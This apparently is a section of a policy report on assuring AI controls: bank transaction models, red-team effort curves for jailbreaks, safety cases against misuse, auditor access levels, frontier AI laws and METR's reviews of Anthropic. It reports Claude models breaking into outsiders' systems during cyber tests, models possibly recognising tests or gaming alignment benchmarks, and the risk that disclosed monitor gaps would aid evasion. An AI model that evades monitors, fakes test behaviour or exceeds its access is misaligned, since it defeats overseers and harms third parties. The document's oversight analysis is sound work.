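With only the certificate, replacing the rules is slightly worse than keeping them. Running both systems is much better, and nearly as good as replacing the rules based on the stronger evidence. But it produces more alerts. If the investigators can't handle the extra work, they may dismiss true alerts from both systems, and the advantage could disappear.

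Parallel running also produces evidence, because each month the bank learns which cases only one system caught. It also strengthens the weakest branch of the bank's case, since a launderer who has learned to get past the new model must still get past the old rules. It doesn't help with the 30 payments that both systems miss.

A supervisor can also limit the scope, for example to payments within the country, where the bank has a better chance of recovering the money. The bank then has to enforce the limit. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction may have little effect if it appears only in technical documents, and they want it built into staff procedures and the software. Starling's restriction on high-risk customers failed because there was no formal check on whether the bank was complying with it.

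Human review is a weaker condition than it sounds. If a person must approve each alert closure the language model proposes, the supervisor should count this as protection only to the extent that the person catches wrong closures planted among the files as a test.

If approval expires after 12 months, the bank has to show that the model still works, whereas with an open-ended approval the supervisor has to show that it no longer does. The bank also needs to keep the old rules in working order, or the supervisor will face strong pressure to renew regardless of the evidence.

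The bank and supervisor should agree in advance on the numbers that would trigger withdrawal. For example, they might use the vendor's refund threshold and agree that the bank will restore the old rules within a week if the model flags fewer than 70 of 100 seeded payments. *The Open-Box Fallacy* also recommends that the firm name the person who decides and record how long it takes to act.

The plan for withdrawal also needs evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby revisit an example in which an AI developer promises to switch off a dangerous function within a week of a new kind of cyber attack. Assessors were 48% confident that the developer would detect the attack in time, 81% that it would then update its safety case, and 56% that it would then switch the function off. Multiplying these figures gives 22% confidence in the whole plan. A bank can raise confidence in its own plan by rehearsing and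 timing the switch back to the old rules.

The evidence a supervisor demands should depend on how severe a failure would be and how easily the firm could reverse it. Engineers already set stricter requirements for higher risks. Civil aviation, for example, has five levels for software, and software at the highest level must meet 71 objectives. Mukundan and colleagues similarly set no universal accuracy threshold, and would have an assessor consider how severe an error would be and whether anyone could undo it.

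If the example bank runs its model alongside the old rules, a failure mostly wastes investigators' time, so a modest seeded test may be enough to begin. Before switching the rules off, the bank should have to strengthen the weakest part of its case with a red-team test of the current version. A filter against requests for help with weapons needs much stronger evidence before it goes into use, because the developer can't take back an answer that someone has already read, even if it can restore an older filter in minutes.

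## Proposals for assuring frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and firms increasingly use these models to build controls. The language model that closes alerts at the example bank might run on an AI company's servers, in which case the bank could send it files and read its answers but couldn't inspect its internals. AI companies also run AI controls, such as filters that block misuse of a chatbot and monitors that watch their AI agents. Someone outside the company has to judge these controls, and most proposals for how to do so date from the past two years.

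### From red-team results to an estimate of harm

A supervisor cannot judge whether a filter is good enough just from knowing that testers needed 30 hours to get past it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use such results to estimate harm. The paper's hypothetical developer is worried about novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a harmful project with an AI assistant's help. The developer sets a limit in advance on the expected harm that the assistant may add.

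1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered.
2. Red-team members try to get answers past the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model) and plots each tester's progress against the time spent.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately. For example, it does not ban testers' accounts, but tells them when it would have done so and adds the time a novice would need to get a new account.
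4. Experts estimate how many novices try each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
5. The developer combines these figures and compares the result with the limit.

The expected damage in a year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the damage from each success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that novices invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards change only *p*. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day and needs extra time *E*(*r*) to get *r* requests past the safeguards, then

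*p*(guarded, at *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, at *r*/*Q*)

The novice can still get as far as with an unguarded assistant, but it takes longer, and many give up first.

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a crime that does $10 million of damage each time it succeeds. Half give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. Getting past the safeguards takes two extra days for every day of work, so a novice gets as much done in 90 days with the guarded assistant as in 30 days with the unguarded one.

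| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 90 days | Successes a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 1 | $10 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 4% | 20% | 12 | $120 million |
| Guarded assistant | 0% | 4% | 2 | $20 million |

The safeguards cut the damage the assistant adds from $110 million a year to $10 million. If the limit were $20 million, the developer could release the model. But if 300 novices tried each year instead of 100, the same safeguards would allow $30 million of added damage, which exceeds the limit. The red team can measure *E*(*r*), but nobody can measure *a* in the same way. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but still think it is better than none. They also warn that a developer who chooses cautious values for every input may raise the alarm too often.

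After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and may buy jailbreaks on black markets as a criminal would. If estimated harm is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices need time to finish their projects, so responding within a month was fast enough. The argument fails for harm that someone can do in a few days or with a handful of requests, a problem they leave open.

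The developer then writes all this up as a safety case, or assurance case. Several of its claims rest on expert judgement alone, including that the test requests are representative and that the model of harm is cautious. The claim that the AI model behaves the same in tests as in use rests partly on a judgement that the language models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to defend that judgement again for each new model.

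A developer can avoid most of this work if its model is too weak to help with the crime. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an "inability" safety case, based on what a model cannot do, from one based on mitigations. An inability case is easier to make, but it holds only until a model gains the missing capability.

### What outsiders are allowed to see

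An outsider's access determines how much of a safety case they can check. Seth and Sankarapu use five levels of access, based on earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The last column applies them to the example bank's alert-closing model.

| Level | What the outsider gets | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (query-only) | Answers to inputs of their choice | Send 300 alert files and count the wrong closures |
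| Outside-the-box | Documents, such as training records and internal test results | Check whether those 300 files were in the training data |
| Grey-box | Some internal figures, such as the probability of each answer | See how close the model came to leaving a file open |
| White-box | The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model | Run probes and activation patching |
| State-embedded | A place inside the company with a government's backing | Find records that nobody selected for them |

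The order is a simplification, since documents and weights provide different evidence. A tester who had the weights but no training records could not easily tell whether the test cases had leaked into the training data. With structured access, outside testers can also use the weights without having a copy, by running agreed analyses on secured machines that the developer controls.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary guidelines and a vetoed bill, with the access outside evaluators normally had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They say an instrument has an audit gap when the evidence it accepts requires more access than evaluators get. Of the seven instruments they discuss in detail, they rated only Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, partly green, meaning that evaluators could already check some of the claims. They rated five amber,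 including the EU's AI Act, because structured access could close the gap, and they rated California's SB 53 red.

Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 ratings against the legal texts, and they acknowledge that the ratings partly reflect a judgement about what evaluators ought to be able to see. Their summary lists the same kinds of evidence for the EU and California but rates the two differently, because they think verifying California's claims about catastrophic capability requires deeper access. However, SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their practices, and it doesn't require anyone to verify those claims. The red rating therefore means that outsiders couldn't confirm what a developer says, even if the developer had fully complied with the law.

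### A pilot for deeper access

Seth and Sankarapu propose starting with a voluntary pilot. A developer makes a claim that a verifier can test, for instance that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. The developer supplies ordinary refusal statistics along with a linear probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body sets minimum standards beforehand: an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations for the patching, and a sign that the mechanism appeared during safety training. The verifier then repeats the analyses in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights hidden. The verifier has a fixed computing budget, such as one high-end chip for a day, and publishes the outcome even if the developer's results don't hold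 up.

The rules on publication and minimum standards would improve almost any test, including a bank's. The probe standard is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues' probe for false reports by AI agents would have met it despite missing most such reports at a 1% false-alarm rate. The pilot is also limited to claims that a verifier can decide on held-out cases, which excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. It could show whether verifiers can reproduce evidence from inside a model, which would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the claims that prompted the pilot.

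Seth and Sankarapu say that current enclaves can run probes and some patching on models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, but not the full set of analyses on models with more than 405 billion.

### Assurance levels and licensed verifiers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, because "independently audited" can mean that someone spent a week reading documents or a year inside the company. The first level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The fourth requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They treat the first level as roughly the best current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Higher levels need deeper access and attention to the whole company, because careless staff or weak security can compromise even a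 sound model.

An assurance level would describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, not what the auditor found. Similarly, a type 2 SOC 2 report involves more work than a type 1 but can still list problems. A supervisor would need both the level and the findings, because a developer could advertise a high level even if the auditor had found serious faults.

Some reformers want the state to license the auditors. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants, license private regulators to achieve them, and require companies to buy the services of one. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, offered an incentive instead. As introduced, it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if such a body certified them.

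Licensing would let a government draw on expertise that it can't hire. But if developers choose among the licensed verifiers, this creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's pollution audits, and the same remedies apply. The government would also have to be willing to withdraw licences and have enough skilled staff to know when to do so.

### What the law requires of developers

Three sets of rules matter most for the leading Western developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models.

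| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Main documents | A safety framework, and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office | A published safety framework, and a public report with each new model | A published safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
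| Outside evaluation | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | Not required, but developers must disclose whether outsiders took part | Not required |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 has penalties, as the table shows, although Seth and Sankarapu say it dropped the civil penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill. It did drop that bill's requirement for outside checks. New York's act creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, which already receives banks' yearly certifications of their monitoring systems. Both state laws could be short-lived. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

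Nearly all the documents in the table come from the developers, and none of these rules sets a minimum detection rate for a misuse filter. However, the European Commission can demand access to a model and test it, and California protects employees who report dangers and penalises false statements. The Code also expects outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

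Developers also have a lot of freedom in what they promise. Mowshowitz reports that the campaigner Nathan Calvin complained that the framework Anthropic wrote for compliance has no binding provisions on the models the company uses internally, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

Even a developer that wants to report everything may miss something. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a whole set. In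 August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but weak evidence that the search found every serious incident, because a search that missed 53% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, and similar models may overlook similar things.

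### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a full safety case. The part on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, builds on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities, that severe misalignment of an unknown and pervasive kind is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if Anthropic were wrong. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of the models. The company lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

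Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR on 20 October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

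METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, which the safety-case literature calls an inability case. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A supervisor who read only that METR "agreed the risk was low" might conclude that the safeguards worked, which METR had not established.

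METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's finding of low risk was therefore weak evidence that the risk was low.

The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and could not have known this without METR. When a firm withholds evidence, a reviewer who has seen it should say whether it makes the control look better or worse.

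METR had also separated the conclusion from the argument in earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage and worried mainly that models' ability to notice tests weakened the results. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

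METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published on 5 November and drew on extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

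### Anthropic's position

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It hopes this will narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others.

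According to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are much better than those METR had agreed to earlier for the October review. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks.

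### Objections and replies

Critics disagree most over the comparison with bank examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that the METR staff who deal with Anthropic would meet the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, which a bank can't do with its examiner.

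METR published harsh findings in October while Anthropic held a veto, so it is hardly a compliant reviewer. But one critical review can't show how METR would act if a finding threatened the access its work depends on. Brundage and colleagues discuss alternatives to having the audited company pay. A law that guaranteed access would address the reviewer's dependence on the company for access better than any promise by the company.

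There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. Six researchers are few for a company of Anthropic's size, and Seth and Sankarapu point out that the main evaluators are mostly in the United States and Britain. The Code of Practice's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage because less experienced people could run tests that experts had designed.

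Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from a review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would undermine human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

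Cotra's argument about the risk of helping competitors is a strong reason to limit what the public and other researchers can see, but hardly a reason to keep evidence from a government supervisor. Bank examiners already read confidential files under a legal duty of secrecy.

Cost is a fairly small problem, at least for the largest developers. A day on a single chip costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and the main expense is skilled people. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks could also serve as the continuous red team, and they offer simpler versions of their method. The full procedure would probably not be worth the expense for a low-risk use.

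Results also go out of date. METR's November review covered models dated 15 July, 97 days before even its October review appeared. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outdated results are most damaging to an inability case, because every gain in capability weakens it.

Reviewers have begun to assess companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, and a progress report by METR (2026) in June argued for periodic reviews of whole companies. Such reviews also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. Changes made between reviews could go unassessed, so a developer would need to agree in advance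 which changes trigger a new review.

### What a bank or security supervisor could use now

The example bank could adopt the effort curve immediately. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to get the first laundering payment past each of two payment models. On the first model, the testers have found a reusable method and can send another payment every hour. On the second, each further payment takes ten more hours. Moving $1 million in payments of $2,000 would take about 540 hours on the first model and 5,030 on the second. A report that gave only the time to the first success would make the models look equal. The bank could then ask its investigators how much time and money a real group would spend, though their answer would be a rough guess.

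With almost no extra effort, a reviewer can also follow METR's practice of stating at the top of a report what they saw, who could veto or redact the report, and whether anything withheld mattered to the conclusions. A supervisor could require the same of the bank's red-team reports and vendor audits, and use the five access levels to describe what the tester saw. For example, "query-only access for two weeks, with the vendor choosing the cases" is more informative than "independently validated".

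If the bank's alert-closing model runs on a frontier model, the supervisor can read what the developer files under the new laws. These filings may describe known weaknesses, recent incidents and any outside involvement in testing. They won't show how many true alerts the model closes, because the developer has never seen the bank's alerts. The bank can measure that itself with query access. The bank should also ask the developer to report relevant incidents to customers when it reports them to a government, since a bank that hears months later can't recheck its closed alerts in time.

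Security supervisors who judge misuse filters can use more of the safety-case method, including the claim tree, the separate test of account bans and the drill for a sudden universal jailbreak. They should treat the final damage figure as a way to compare safeguards and find the assumptions that matter most. They should not yet base a sign-off on evidence from secure enclaves, and they can't count on finding a licensed verifier for a given model.
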